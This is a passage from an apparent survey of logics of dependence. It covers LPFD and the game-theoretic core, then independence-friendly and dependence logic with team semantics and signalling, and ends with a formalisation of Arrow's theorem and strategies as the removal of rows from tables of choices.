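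Their operator holds fixed the truth values of a set Γ of formulas, whereas LPFD holds fixed the choices of a set of players. If Γ contains a formula for each of Bob's strategies, such as "Bob defects", then ¬⟨Γ⟩^<_Ann ⊤ means that Ann is playing a best response, since no state where these formulas have the same truth values as in the current state is strictly better for her. The conjunction of such formulas for all players expresses Nash equilibrium.

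When Γ is finite, we can eliminate the clause. We list every combination of truth values that the formulas in Γ could have, and state that whichever combination holds now also holds at the better state. For n formulas this gives up to 2ⁿ cases. If a player has infinitely many options, Γ must be infinite and this method fails. In LPFD, a player's name in the first index covers all of that player's options, however many there are.

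Van Benthem and colleagues' logic can therefore express Nash equilibrium in finite games. But it has separate operators for "at least as good" and "strictly better", and strong Pareto optimality requires both comparisons at once, for different players. Chen and colleagues designed the second and third indices to combine them.

They also ask whether LFD would lose anything if every variable had only two values, such as true and false. One two-valued variable per player is not enough in general, because tables with two options per player satisfy extra laws of dependence. But several such variables per player can encode any finite number of options, just as binary digits encode numbers.

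### Laws of preference and tables that must be infinite

The axioms for LPFD extend those for LFD. The Transfer law becomes

(D_X S ∧ ⟦S, Y, Z⟧φ) → ⟦X, Y, Z⟧φ.

If X's choices determine those of S, any improvement that leaves X's choices unchanged also leaves S's choices unchanged. So whatever holds after every improvement that leaves S's choices unchanged also holds after every improvement that leaves X's choices unchanged.

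Other axioms describe how preferences combine. Suppose a first move between rows is strictly better for Ann and at least as good for Bob, and a second move is at least as good for Ann and strictly better for Bob. By one axiom, the two moves together are strictly better for both. By another, if a move leaves everyone in a group at least as well off, then either some member is strictly better off or moving back would also leave everyone in the group at least as well off.

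Chen and colleagues prove that their axioms are complete. If the set of players is finite, one more axiom is necessary, because fixing every player's choice fixes the whole profile, and no player can prefer a profile to itself. The law that derives equilibrium from dependence relies on this fact.

Koudijs proved that an LFD formula that is true in some table is also true in a finite one. This is no longer so when we add preferences. Consider the formula

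⟪∅, ∅, {z}⟫⊤ ∧ ⟦∅, ∅, {z}⟧⟪∅, ∅, {z}⟫⊤,

which means that some row is strictly better for z than the current one, and that for every such row there is another that is better still. It is true if z names a whole number and receives that amount. In a finite table, a series of ever better rows would eventually return to an earlier row, and by transitivity that row would be strictly better than itself.

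LPFD is still decidable because its procedure, like LFD's, searches for a finite set of types rather than a table. Chen and colleagues show how to unroll any suitable set of types into a table, which may be infinite. LPFD contains LFD, so it too becomes undecidable for three or more players if we consider only full tables.

### Names for profiles

LPFD compares other rows with the current one, but after an operator has taken us to another row, the formula cannot refer back to the row where we started. *Hybrid logics* solve this problem with *nominals*, names that are each true at exactly one state. Chen and colleagues add nominals to LPFD and call the result HLPFD. If n names a row, then ⟪∅, {x}, ∅⟫n is true at a row t exactly when the row named n is at least as good as t for x.

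Names also let the modalities express dependence. At the row named n,

D_X y ↔ 𝔻_X 𝔼_{y} n.

The right-hand side means that every row agreeing with n on X also agrees with n on y. We can also express dependence under a condition φ, which LFD cannot do, because 𝔻_X (φ → 𝔼_{y} n) is true at n exactly when D^φ_X y is. Chen and colleagues give complete axioms for HLPFD but leave open whether it is decidable.

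### Choosing a group to join

*Cooperative game theory* studies what groups of players can achieve by acting together. To describe groups in a table, Chen and colleagues redefine a player's choice as a group and a plan that specifies an action for each of its members. Ann might choose to cooperate on her own or to join Bob in the plan "Ann cooperates and Bob defects".

A profile is realizable only if every player chooses a group they belong to, and all members of that group choose the same group and plan. Each model must also include every way of dividing the players into groups, and merging groups must not remove any combination of actions. Players must be able to compare any two profiles, and their preferences must depend only on what everyone does, not on who joined whom.

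For the Prisoner's Dilemma this gives eight profiles.

| Groups | Actions of Ann and Bob | Pay-offs | Nash equilibrium | In the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate | C, C | 9, 9 | no | no |
| separate | C, D | 0, 10 | no | no |
| separate | D, C | 10, 0 | no | no |
| separate | D, D | 1, 1 | yes | no |
| joint plan | C, C | 9, 9 | yes | yes |
| joint plan | C, D | 0, 10 | yes | no |
| joint plan | D, C | 10, 0 | yes | no |
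| joint plan | D, D | 1, 1 | yes | no |

Dependence shows which groups have formed. Under a joint plan, Ann's choice contains the whole plan, so it fixes Bob's choice, and his fixes hers. When they act separately, each player's choice occurs with two choices by the other, so neither fixes the other. In general, Chen and colleagues prove that X has formed as a group exactly when

p_X = ⋀_{i∈X} D_{i} X ∧ ⋀_{j∉X} ¬D_X j

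is true. Each member's choice fixes those of all the members, and the members' choices together fix nobody else's.

This result requires the extra assumption that, if the players divide into just two groups, neither group's choice completely fixes the other's. Without it, p_X could be true of people who never agreed on anything. Suppose that Ann and Bob act separately, but some obstacle allows only the combinations CC and DD. Each choice would then fix the other, and they would count as a group under the formula. Mutual dependence is therefore evidence of an agreement only in models that exclude other sources of dependence.

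### The core

The *core* contains the outcomes that no group has reason to abandon. In these models, a profile s is in the core when it meets two conditions.

1. All the players have formed a single group.
2. No group X could form and adopt a plan that makes every member strictly better off than at s, whatever the players outside X do.

We can check the four joint plans of the Prisoner's Dilemma one by one.

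- *CC*: Ann could leave and defect, but she would earn only 1 if Bob defected too, so she cannot guarantee more than 9. The same goes for Bob. No other joint plan is better for both. CC is in the core.
- *CD*: Ann earns 0, and by leaving and defecting she would get at least 1. CD is not in the core.
- *DC*: Bob can leave in the same way. DC is not in the core.
- *DD*: Neither player can guarantee more than 1 alone, but together they could adopt CC and earn 9 each. DD is not in the core.

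All four joint plans are Nash equilibria, but only because neither player can change their choice while the other's stays fixed. If Bob's choice stays "join Ann in the plan CC", Ann's only admissible choice is to join him in it. If Ann and Bob each chose to cooperate separately, the result would not be an equilibrium, because Ann could defect while Bob cooperated.

HLPFD can express that the row named n is in the core:

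p_V ∧ ⋀_{X≠∅} 𝔻_∅ (p_X → 𝔼_X ⋁_{x∈X} ⟪∅, {x}, ∅⟫n).

V is the set of all players, and ⋁ joins formulas with "or". The formula is true at n when all players are in one group and, wherever a group X forms, its plan allows some row that is no better than n for at least one member of X.

The name n refers to the profile that the others must beat. *Alternating-time temporal logic*, which describes what groups can force over many moves, has no such names. According to *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026), when each player either wins or loses, the logic can still express that the core is not empty. A group then benefits from leaving exactly when all its members are currently losing and can together ensure that they all win, so the formula only has to record who is losing. With numerical pay-offs, the amount that a group must exceed depends on the profile it is leaving,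 and the direct formula no longer works. The paper leaves open whether a less direct formula exists.

The condition "whatever the players outside X do" matters because, as *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) points out, whether a group gains by leaving depends on how the remaining players behave. That paper considers the same cautious requirement, which game theorists know from the *α-core*. CC is in the core because this requirement makes leaving hard to justify. If Ann expected Bob to go on cooperating after she left, she would expect to earn 10 and would leave.

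Even so, the core can be empty. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol choose between x, y and z by majority vote, and x wins if they all vote differently. Ann prefers x to y and y to z. Bob prefers y to z and z to x. Carol prefers z to x and x to y. If all three plan on x, Bob and Carol would both rather have z and can force it with two votes. Similarly, Ann and Carol would overturn y in favour of x, and Ann and Bob would overturn z in favour of y.

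Every profile in the core is weakly Pareto optimal. Suppose some other profile were strictly better for everyone. Merging groups removes no combination of actions, so all the players could adopt that profile's actions as a joint plan. Preferences depend only on actions, so this plan would make everyone strictly better off, which the definition of the core excludes.

Chen and colleagues also define a core for any division of the players into groups. A profile is in this core if every group has formed and no part of a group can guarantee its members a better result while the players outside the group keep their current choices. This is the ordinary core when there is a single group and Nash equilibrium when every player is alone, in which case the separate DD profile qualifies. For any division, a profile in the core is weakly Pareto optimal for each group, given what the others are doing.

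### Is a stable group a collective agent?

Philosophers often appeal to the participants' intentions to explain how a collective action differs from several individual actions that happen to go together. Chen and colleagues look at stability instead and distinguish three levels of group action.

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Coalitional effectiveness | X's current choices guarantee φ. |
| Collective effectiveness | In addition, the members have chosen to act as a group. |
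| Core effectiveness | In addition, the group is in its core, given the others' choices. |

They argue that collective agency requires at least core effectiveness.

The step from coalitional to collective effectiveness captures a real difference. Two players who cooperate separately and two who follow a joint plan do the same things and get the same pay-offs, but only in the second case does either player's choice refer to the other. The models do not explain how such a choice becomes binding. According to Chen and colleagues, a binding agreement would be enough, as would both players starting to reason as a team. Joint cooperation is stable because the models do not allow a player to abandon a plan while the others carry out their parts, but people who make promises can often do so.

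The further requirement of stability is less convincing. Stability seems necessary for a group to stay together, but people can act together on a plan that some of them would do better to abandon. If Ann and Bob carry out the joint plan CD, they act together, even though Ann would gain by leaving. In the voting example the core is empty, so this requirement implies that the three voters could never act as a collective, even if they signed a contract and kept it.

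### Needing another player's action

"Dependence" can also concern results rather than choices. Ann depends on Bob when she needs him to do something for her. Research on this relation began in the social sciences and later spread to computer science. *Dependence in games and dependence games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2011) defines it in terms of game theory. Player i depends on player j for a profile s when j's choice in s is a best response *for i*, meaning that no other choice by j would give i a better result, given what everyone else does in s. In a stronger version, j's choice must be best for i whatever the others do.

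LPFD can express the first version. If players can compare any two rows, i depends on j for the current profile exactly when

⟦−{j}, ∅, {i}⟧⊥

is true. The first index determines whose choice may vary, and the third determines whose preferences count. When i and j are the same player, this is the formula for a best response. A profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player depends on themselves for it.

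In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Bob depend on each other for CC, since either's payoff would drop from 9 to 0 if the other defected. Yet D_Ann Bob and D_Bob Ann are both false, because all four combinations are admissible. So a player can need another's choice without influencing it or even having information about it.

With more players, dependence can be circular. In an example by Grossi and Turrini, three jurors all want the defendant found guilty, but each would prefer to vote innocent and leave the guilty votes to the others. If they all vote guilty, each gets a payoff of 3. The table shows what happens when one of them switches to innocent.

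| Who votes innocent | Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Juror 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| juror 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| juror 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| juror 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Juror 1 depends on juror 2 for the unanimous vote, because juror 1's payoff would drop to 2 if juror 2 switched. Likewise, juror 2 depends on juror 3, and juror 3 on juror 1. No juror depends on themselves, since each would gain by switching, so the profile is not an equilibrium. But each juror does what one of the others needs, and in return gets what they need from the third.

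Grossi and Turrini call a profile *reciprocal* when we can divide the players into groups, each connected by a cycle of this kind. A player who depends on themselves counts as a cycle of one. They prove that a profile is reciprocal exactly when the players can make it an equilibrium by exchanging control of their choices while keeping their own preferences.

- *From cycles to an exchange.* Give each player control of the choice made by the next player in their cycle. Everyone gets control of exactly one choice, and that choice is already the best one for them, so nobody wants to change it.
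- *From an exchange to cycles.* Suppose the profile is an equilibrium after an exchange. Each player then controls a choice that is the best one for them, so each depends on the player who originally made it. If we follow these dependences from any player, we eventually return to that player, because no two players control the same choice.

Juror 1 would cast juror 2's vote, juror 2 would cast juror 3's, and juror 3 would cast juror 1's. Nobody would then want to change the vote they control. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Bob would choose each other's actions, and each would make the other cooperate.

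They illustrate such an exchange with an example from Rohit Parikh. Someone offers 100 dollars to whichever of two horsemen owns the slower horse. Each rides as slowly as possible, so the race never finishes. A passerby then advises them to swap horses. Now each wants to ride fast, so that their own horse loses and they win the money.

Grossi and Turrini also connect these exchanges with the core. They call a profile together with an exchange an *agreement* if the exchange makes each player's part of the profile the best choice whatever the others do. They then define a game in which groups can force outcomes only through agreements, and prove that its core consists of the outcomes of agreements that no group can improve on. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two agreements, one in which the players keep their own choices and defect, and one in which they exchange them and cooperate. Both players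 prefer the second, so only CC is in this core.

Reciprocity implies that such an exchange would work, but the players may have no way to make it. The horsemen can swap horses, but two players who choose separately and without contact cannot swap decisions, and each still gains by defecting.

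## Choosing without seeing: independence-friendly logic and dependence logic

Two players who choose separately can still agree on a plan beforehand, but what the plan can achieve depends on what each will see when choosing. LFD's atoms describe value dependence, not what a player can see. *Independence-friendly logic* and *dependence logic* treat a sentence as a game in which "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃) are moves, and their formulas can limit which earlier moves a player may use when making a later one.

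### Truth as a winning strategy

The game for a first-order sentence is played on a *domain*, the collection of things the variables range over. The *verifier* tries to show the sentence is true, and the *falsifier* tries to show it is false. We first rewrite the sentence so that "not" occurs only in front of atomic formulas. The players then work through it from the outside in.

- At ∀x, the falsifier picks a value for x.
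- At ∃x, the verifier picks a value for x.
- At φ ∧ ψ, the falsifier chooses which of the two formulas to continue with.
- At φ ∨ ψ, the verifier chooses.
- At an atomic formula or its negation, the game ends. The verifier wins if the formula is true of the chosen values, and otherwise the falsifier wins.

A sentence is true if the verifier has a winning strategy and false if the falsifier has one. In the domain {1, 2}, for example, ∀x∃y (x = y) is true, because the verifier sees x and can copy it. The sentence ∃y∀x (x = y) is false, because the verifier has to move first and the falsifier can then pick the other number.

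Galliani (2008), in *Game values and equilibria for undetermined sentences of Dependence Logic*, proves that this definition agrees with the usual definition of truth. The definition also gives the law of excluded middle, that every sentence is true or false. The game ends after a limited number of moves, always has a winner, and lets both players see every move, so by a theorem of Zermelo's one of them has a winning strategy. If the verifier has none, the falsifier can keep the game in positions where the verifier still has none until it ends with a win for the falsifier.

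### Hiding a move

In first-order logic, a choice may depend on every choice whose quantifier comes earlier in the formula, so we cannot directly state that y₁ depends only on x₁ and y₂ only on x₂. In 1961 Leon Henkin introduced *branching quantifiers* to express this, with ∀x₁∃y₁ written in one row and ∀x₂∃y₂ in another. With this prefix, φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) is true when there are functions f and g such that φ(x₁, f(x₁), x₂, g(x₂)) is true for all x₁ and x₂.

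We can think of the verifier as two partners in separate rooms. The falsifier gives x₁ to the first, who answers y₁, and gives x₂ to the second, who answers y₂. The partners can agree on f and g beforehand, but they cannot talk during the game.

Suppose they first announce an element z and then must meet three conditions. If they receive the same element, they must give the same answer. If they receive different elements, they must give different answers. Neither may ever answer z. The first condition makes f and g the same function, the second makes it one-to-one, and the third means that it never takes the value z. A domain has such a function if and only if it is infinite. The branching sentence that describes this game is therefore true in exactly the infinite domains, a condition that no first-order sentence can express.

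In 1989 Jaakko Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu replaced Henkin's rows of quantifiers with a slash, creating independence-friendly logic. The quantifier (∃y/{x}) means "there is a y, chosen without seeing x". The verifier can still pick any value, but may use only *uniform* strategies, which choose the same y in any two plays that differ only in the hidden values.

If we hide x in the copying sentence, we get ∀x(∃y/{x}) (x = y). In the domain {1, 2}, the verifier's uniform strategies are to always pick 1 and to always pick 2.

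| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | verifier wins | falsifier wins |
| x = 2 | falsifier wins | verifier wins |

This is Matching Pennies, in which neither player has a winning strategy, so the sentence is neither true nor false. Logicians call such a sentence *undetermined*.

The slashed sentence is true in the same domains as ∃y∀x (x = y), namely those with a single element, because in both games the verifier needs one y that equals every x. In {1, 2}, however, ∃y∀x (x = y) is false and the slashed sentence is undetermined. The verifier is no better off choosing y without seeing x than choosing it first, but the falsifier can no longer win by seeing y and then choosing a different x.

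### Values for undetermined sentences

In Matching Pennies, a player who chooses by tossing a coin wins half the time, whatever the other does. *Equilibrium semantics* applies this idea to undetermined sentences. It defines the *value* of a sentence as the highest probability of winning that the verifier can guarantee by randomising.

In a domain with n elements, the value of ∀x(∃y/{x}) (x = y) is 1/n. If the verifier picks y uniformly at random, y matches any x with probability 1/n. If the falsifier picks x in the same way, no choice of y matches it with a higher probability.

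Other games produce other fractions. If the verifier names q different things, the falsifier secretly picks one, and the verifier has p guesses, then the verifier wins with probability p/q. Galliani writes this game as a sentence in which the verifier names strings of elements if the domain has fewer than q elements. In a finite domain with at least two elements, every fraction between 0 and 1 is therefore the value of some sentence. No other value is possible, because finding the value is a linear programming problem with rational coefficients.

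In a finite domain, the chances of winning that the two players can guarantee always sum to 1. This can fail in an infinite domain. For example, in ∀x(∃y/{x}) (y > x) over the natural numbers, the verifier has to name a higher number than the falsifier without seeing the falsifier's choice. However the verifier randomises, very high numbers are very unlikely, so the falsifier can name a number that the verifier almost never exceeds. The verifier can do the same to the falsifier, so neither can guarantee any positive chance of winning.

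The results for finite domains require the players to randomise once, over complete strategies. Galliani has them randomise separately at each move, and then the results can fail. Suppose the falsifier picks x from {1, 2}, and the verifier then picks y and z from the same set without seeing x, and picks z without seeing y. The verifier wins if y and z are equal and differ from x. By tossing one coin to decide between "both 1" and "both 2", the verifier wins half the time. With a separate coin for each choice, the verifier wins only a quarter of the time, and no other way of randomising the choices separately guarantees more. The falsifier can guarantee winning only half the time, so the two guaranteed chances sum to three quarters rather than one.

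### Signalling

We can make the undetermined sentence true by adding a quantifier that seems to do nothing:

∀x∃z(∃y/{x}) (x = y).

The variable z does not occur in x = y, so in first-order logic ∃z would make no difference. But here the verifier can see x when choosing z, and can see z when choosing y. The verifier therefore wins in every domain by setting z equal to x and then y equal to z. In the domain {1, 2}, this strategy allows two plays.

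| x | z | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Logicians call this *signalling*. We can think of the verifier as two partners, one who sees x and chooses z, and another who sees only z and chooses y. In the table of plays, x determines y, so D_x y is true in every row, even though the partner who chose y never saw x. A slash therefore restricts choice dependence but does not rule out value dependence.

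To prevent the signal, we must also hide z by writing (∃y/{x, z}). For the same reason, Henkin's branching quantifier becomes ∀x₁∃y₁∀x₂(∃y₂/{x₁, y₁}). If we hid only x₁, the second partner could learn it from the first partner's answer. In Hintikka's original version, the verifier's choices could never depend on the verifier's earlier choices, so ∃z could not carry a signal. Galliani follows Wilfrid Hodges, who found little advantage in that rule, and lets each choice depend on every earlier one that the formula does not hide.

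### Teams

The usual definition of truth evaluates a formula at a single *assignment*, which gives each variable one value. This is not enough for slashed quantifiers, because the assignment x = 1, y = 1 does not show whether the verifier used x to choose y. We have to compare this choice of y with the verifier's choice when x = 2.

Hintikka thought that the meaning of a formula in independence-friendly logic could not be defined naturally from the meanings of its parts. Hodges gave such a definition in 1997 by evaluating formulas at sets of assignments, now called *teams*. A team is a table with one column per variable, and each row represents a position that the game may have reached.

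- A team satisfies an atomic formula or its negation if the formula is true in every row.
- It satisfies φ ∧ ψ if it satisfies both.
- It satisfies φ ∨ ψ if we can divide its rows into two parts, which may overlap, so that one part satisfies φ and the other ψ.
- It satisfies ∀xφ if φ is satisfied once we replace each row with a copy for every value of x.
- It satisfies ∃xφ if we can give x at least one value in each row so that the new team satisfies φ.

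A sentence is true if it is satisfied by the team whose only row is the empty assignment. For sentences without slashes, this agrees with the usual definition.

Jouko Väänänen's *dependence logic* (2007) drops the slash and adds an atom, =(x, y), to first-order logic. A team satisfies this atom when y globally depends on x. Several variables can take the place of x, or none, and =(y) means that y has the same value in every row.

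In dependence logic, the sentence about choosing y without seeing x becomes

∀x∃y (=(y) ∧ x = y).

Over the domain {1, 2}, ∀x produces a team with two rows. The verifier can then assign one value of y to each row in four ways.

| | Always 1 | Always 2 | Copy x | Pick the other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y when x = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| y when x = 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| =(y) | satisfied | satisfied | not satisfied | not satisfied |
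| x = y | not satisfied | not satisfied | satisfied | not satisfied |

None of them satisfies both formulas. Giving y two values in one row does not help, because =(y) then fails. The sentence is therefore not true.

The signalling sentence becomes ∀x∃z∃y (=(z, y) ∧ x = y), and the two-row table of plays satisfies the part in the outer brackets. The table also satisfies =(x, y), since =(z, y) requires z to determine y but allows x to determine it too.

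### Independence atoms

In 2013, Erich Grädel and Väänänen introduced an atom that does exclude signals. A team satisfies x ⊥ y when x and y are globally independent, meaning that every value of x in the team occurs with every value of y. If we add x ⊥ y to the signalling sentence, it is no longer true in {1, 2}, because x and y would have to match in every row and also occur in every combination.

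Deleting a row from a team can never make =(x, y) fail, since the remaining rows contain no new pair that could disagree. But if a team consists of the four combinations of two values each for x and y, deleting any row makes x ⊥ y fail. Galliani and Väänänen explain in *On Dependence Logic* that a team that satisfies a formula of dependence logic still satisfies it after we remove rows, so no formula of dependence logic is equivalent to x ⊥ y. For sentences, which have no free variables, however, dependence logic and independence logic have the same expressive power.

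### Expressive power and proofs

A strategy for the verifier consists of functions that turn what the verifier sees into choices. Every sentence of these logics is therefore equivalent to a sentence of *existential second-order logic*, which has the form "there are functions f, g, … such that", followed by a first-order statement. Every sentence of existential second-order logic is also equivalent to a sentence in each of these logics, so the logics with branching quantifiers, slashes, dependence atoms and independence atoms all have the same expressive power at the level of sentences.

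On finite domains, this class can express exactly the properties in NP, as Ronald Fagin proved in 1974. These are the properties for which a positive answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate is the verifier's strategy, which may be hard to find.

Even without quantifiers, it can be hard to check whether a given team satisfies a formula. Barlag, Hannula and colleagues (2026), in *Aspects of Coherence in Dependence Logic*, cite Jarmo Kontinen's proof that the problem is NP-complete for

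=(x, y) ∨ =(u, v) ∨ =(u, v).

To satisfy this formula, a team must split into three parts, one in which x determines y and two in which u determines v. There may be a great many ways to split it. A single dependence atom is easy to check, because any violation involves just two rows. More generally, a formula is *k-coherent* if a team satisfies it whenever all its subteams of k rows do. Barlag and colleagues prove that a formula without quantifiers is k-coherent for some k exactly when a first-order statement about the table can replace it. No procedure can determine whether any given formula with quantifiers is 2-coherent, and it is not known whether one exists for formulas without quantifiers.

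Dependence logic has no complete proof system. To see why, let ψ be a sentence that is true in exactly the infinite domains, such as

∃x∀y∃z (=(z, y) ∧ z ≠ x).

Here z determines y, so different values of y need different values of z, and none of these may be x. This again gives a one-to-one function that misses an element. For any first-order sentence φ, "φ or ψ" is valid exactly when φ is true in every finite domain. A complete proof system would therefore let a computer list all the first-order sentences true in every finite domain, which Boris Trakhtenbrot proved impossible in 1950.

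Partial systems do exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dependence Logic* (2017), Juha Kontinen and Väänänen found rules that derive every first-order consequence of a set of dependence-logic premises. If we replace quantified variables with finitely many propositions, each true or false, there are only finitely many teams, and the difficulty disappears. In *Labelled Sequent Calculi for Propositional Team Logics*, Barbero, Girlando and colleagues (2026) give complete proof systems for four such logics and a proof search that always terminates.

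Väänänen also added dependence atoms to modal logic, where a team is a set of states. The formula □=(p, q) holds at a state if, among the states linked to it, the truth value of p determines that of q. Lohmann and Vollmer (2018), in *Complexity Results for Modal Dependence Logic*, report Merlijn Sevenster's result that deciding whether a formula can be true is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. Polynomial memory is enough for ordinary modal logic, and also for modal dependence logic if we limit how many propositions can appear on the determining side of an atom. The limit matters because a function of n propositions has 2ⁿ cases.

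### Connectives that are no longer classical

Because "or" divides a team, joining a formula to itself with "or" can weaken it. The formula =(x, y) ∨ =(x, y) is weaker than =(x, y), since it requires only that we can divide the rows into two parts so that x determines y within each. Each value of x may therefore occur with up to two values of y.

Negating a sentence swaps the roles of verifier and falsifier in the game, so if neither has a winning strategy, neither the sentence nor its negation is true. Only the empty team satisfies the negation of a dependence atom. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can infer almost nothing about which teams satisfy a formula's negation from which teams satisfy the formula. For any two formulas φ and ψ that cannot both be satisfied, some formula is equivalent to φ while its negation is equivalent to ψ.

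We could instead add a classical negation, so that a team satisfies the negation of a formula exactly when it does not satisfy the formula. The resulting *team logic* has the full power of second-order logic. Within dependence logic itself, only sentences equivalent to first-order ones have a classical negation.

### Fixed tables and new rows

Baltag and van Benthem contrast LFD with these logics, most of which give up some classical laws. LFD keeps those laws because it evaluates each formula at one row, and the table of admissible profiles is part of the model. Its modalities only move between rows already in the table, while the quantifiers of dependence logic can create new ones.

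In the table for one chair, with rows LL, RL and RR, Ann sits if she plays L and Bob sits if he plays R. Let φ mean that they are not both sitting. Both φ and the LFD formula 𝔻_Ann φ are true in every row, because 𝔻_Ann ranges only over Bob's admissible choices. If we treat the same table as a team and the two players as variables, the team satisfies φ but not ∀Bob φ. The quantifier gives Bob both options in every row, which adds the missing row LR, where both sit.

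LFD describes the dependences in a given table. Dependence logic can also express that some way of choosing produces a given pattern of dependence. It has second-order power because it can quantify over possible strategies, while LFD stays within first-order logic and is decidable.

A team can also represent a person's beliefs, if its rows are the states the person considers possible. Galliani and Väänänen develop this reading, in which =(x) means that the person knows the value of x, like the operator Kv. Galliani's *Transition semantics* interprets formulas as claims about what a player can reach in a game of imperfect information against Nature.

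### Arrow's theorem as a fact about dependence

Voting is an example with many agents. Each voter ranks some alternatives, and a rule turns the rankings into a single ranking for the group. Majority voting does not always produce such a ranking. In the voting example with the empty core, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, which is a cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least three alternatives, any rule that satisfies a few reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator.

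Others had expressed Arrow's theorem in propositional, first-order, modal and higher-order logic. Pacuit and Yang (2016), in *Dependence and Independence in Social Choice*, used the logics of dependence and independence. Yang (2018), in *Analyzing Arrow's Theorem Through Dependence and Independence Logic*, treats the voters' rankings as variables v₁, …, vₙ and the group's ranking as another variable u, so each row of a team is an election. Let P_ab(v) be 1 if the ranking v places a above b, and 0 otherwise. An *inclusion atom*, x ⊆ y, means that every value x takes in the team is also a value y takes in the team.

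| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | =(v₁, …, vₙ, u) | The voters' rankings determine the group's. |
| Universal domain | ∀x (x ⊆ vᵢ) and vᵢ ⊥ (all other voters), for each i | Voters may have any rankings, in any combination. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | =(P_ab(v₁), …, P_ab(vₙ), P_ab(u)), for all a and b | How the group ranks a and b depends only on how the voters rank a and b. |
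| Unanimity | (P_ab(v₁) = 1 ∧ … ∧ P_ab(vₙ) = 1) → P_ab(u) = 1, for all a and b | If every voter ranks a above b, so does the group. |

The third condition is a dependence atom, despite its name. The independence atoms in the second condition make the table of votes a full model. Pairwise independence would not be enough, as in the parity game.

A set of voters is *decisive* if, for any a and b, the group ranks a above b whenever every voter in the set does. A dictator is a single decisive voter. Arrow's theorem concludes that one voter decides all elections, so the formula "v₁ is decisive or v₂ is decisive or …" needs a *global* disjunction, which a team satisfies only if the whole team satisfies one of the alternatives. With the "or" that divides teams, different voters could decide different elections.

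The main step in the proof shows that if we divide a decisive set into two groups, C and D, one of them is decisive. By universal domain, some election has these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Everyone in C | a, b, c |
| Everyone in D | b, c, a |
| Everyone else | c, a, b |

1. Everyone in C and D ranks b above c. Together they are decisive, so the group does too.
2. Suppose that the group ranks a above c. Only the voters in C do so. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the group ranks a above c in every election where exactly the voters in C do.
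3. Otherwise the group ranks c above a. Since it ranks b above c, it also ranks b above a. Only the voters in D do so, and the same reasoning applies to D.

Either way, one of the two groups prevails on one pair of alternatives against everyone else. Similar arguments extend its power to every pair and every election. By unanimity, the set of all voters is decisive. We separate one voter from the rest, and either that voter is decisive or the rest are. If the rest are, we separate another voter from them, and continue until a single decisive voter remains.

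Arrow's theorem has a formal proof in independence logic, because being decisive is a first-order condition and the partial proof systems also cover conclusions that join such conditions with a global disjunction. According to its acknowledgements, *Negation and partial axiomatizations of dependence and independence logic revisited* (2016) grew out of discussions with Pacuit about this formalisation. *Complete logics for elementary team properties* (2019) shows that the theorem can also be formally proved in a weaker team logic that has a complete proof system.

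Yang describes Arrow's theorem as strengthening a dependence. It starts from the assumption that all the voters' rankings together determine the group's, and concludes that one voter's ranking does so alone. If we reverse the unanimity condition, so that the group ranks a below b whenever every voter ranks a above b, then the group's ranking is always the exact opposite of some particular voter's. This variant follows from Arrow's theorem by reversing the group's ranking.

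## Why one action follows another: strategies, programs and causes

In Arrow's theorem, the group's ranking depends on the voters' rankings because a voting rule is in force. Players can likewise make one choice depend on another by adopting a strategy. An agreement or a common cause can produce the same pattern in a table of choices, although the players may then have reason to choose differently.

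### Strategies remove rows

Suppose Ann moves left (L) or right (R), and Bob sees her move and then moves left or right himself. The game has four histories, LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is Ann's move. Baltag and van Benthem treat the histories as rows of a table. All four can occur, so neither move depends on the other. If Bob's strategy is to copy Ann, only LL and RR remain, and Ann's move determines his.

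Bob has four strategies, and each of them leaves two rows.

| Bob's strategy | Remaining rows | D_Ann Bob | D_Bob Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy Ann | LL, RR | true | true |
| do the opposite | LR, RL | true | true |
| always left | LL, RL | true | false |
| always right | LR, RR | true | false |

In general, a strategy by which y responds to X reduces a table M to a smaller table N, where D_X y is true in every row of N and every combination of choices that X makes in M still occurs in N. Baltag and van Benthem call the second condition *X-richness*. Without it, deleting every row except LL would count as a strategy for Bob, even though it would also take away Ann's choice. If Ann has m options, Bob has n, and every combination can occur, there are nᵐ such tables N, one for each function from her options to his.

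As with teams, removing rows can destroy independence but not dependence. For example, I_Ann Bob is true in the four-row table and false once Bob copies Ann. Baltag and van Benthem leave the full logic of strategic choice as an open problem.

Baltag and van Benthem argue that Bob's move depends on Ann's, even though he chose his strategy before she moved, without regard to what she would do. Calling his move independent for that reason, they say, confuses planning before the game with play during it.

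Removing a row can also change what another player has reason to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann can end the game at once or pass the turn to Bob, who then chooses between two outcomes.

| Ann | Bob | Pay-off to Ann | Pay-off to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ends the game | – | 1 | 0 |
| passes | takes | 0 | 3 |
| passes | shares | 2 | 2 |

Ann expects Bob to take, so she ends the game, and both earn less than if she had passed and he had shared. She can defend her choice by telling Bob, "If I had passed, you would have taken," which is a claim about a history that never occurs. If Bob could commit to sharing before Ann moved, the middle row of the table, where she passes and he takes, would disappear, and Ann would pass. But once she has passed, Bob earns more by taking, so the row can be removed only if something makes him keep his commitment.

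### Strategies that use only what a player sees

If Bob cannot see Ann's move, the same four histories can occur, but he can no longer copy her. His strategy must be uniform, like the verifier's in independence-friendly logic, so he can only play "always left" or "always right". If y observes the choices of the players in Z, a uniform strategy for y must make D_Z y true in every row that the strategy leaves. When Bob sees nothing, Z is empty, and D_∅ Bob means that he makes the same move in all these rows.

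The full table does not show whether Bob can see. Suppose he wins by moving in the opposite direction to Ann. The Stanford Encyclopedia writes

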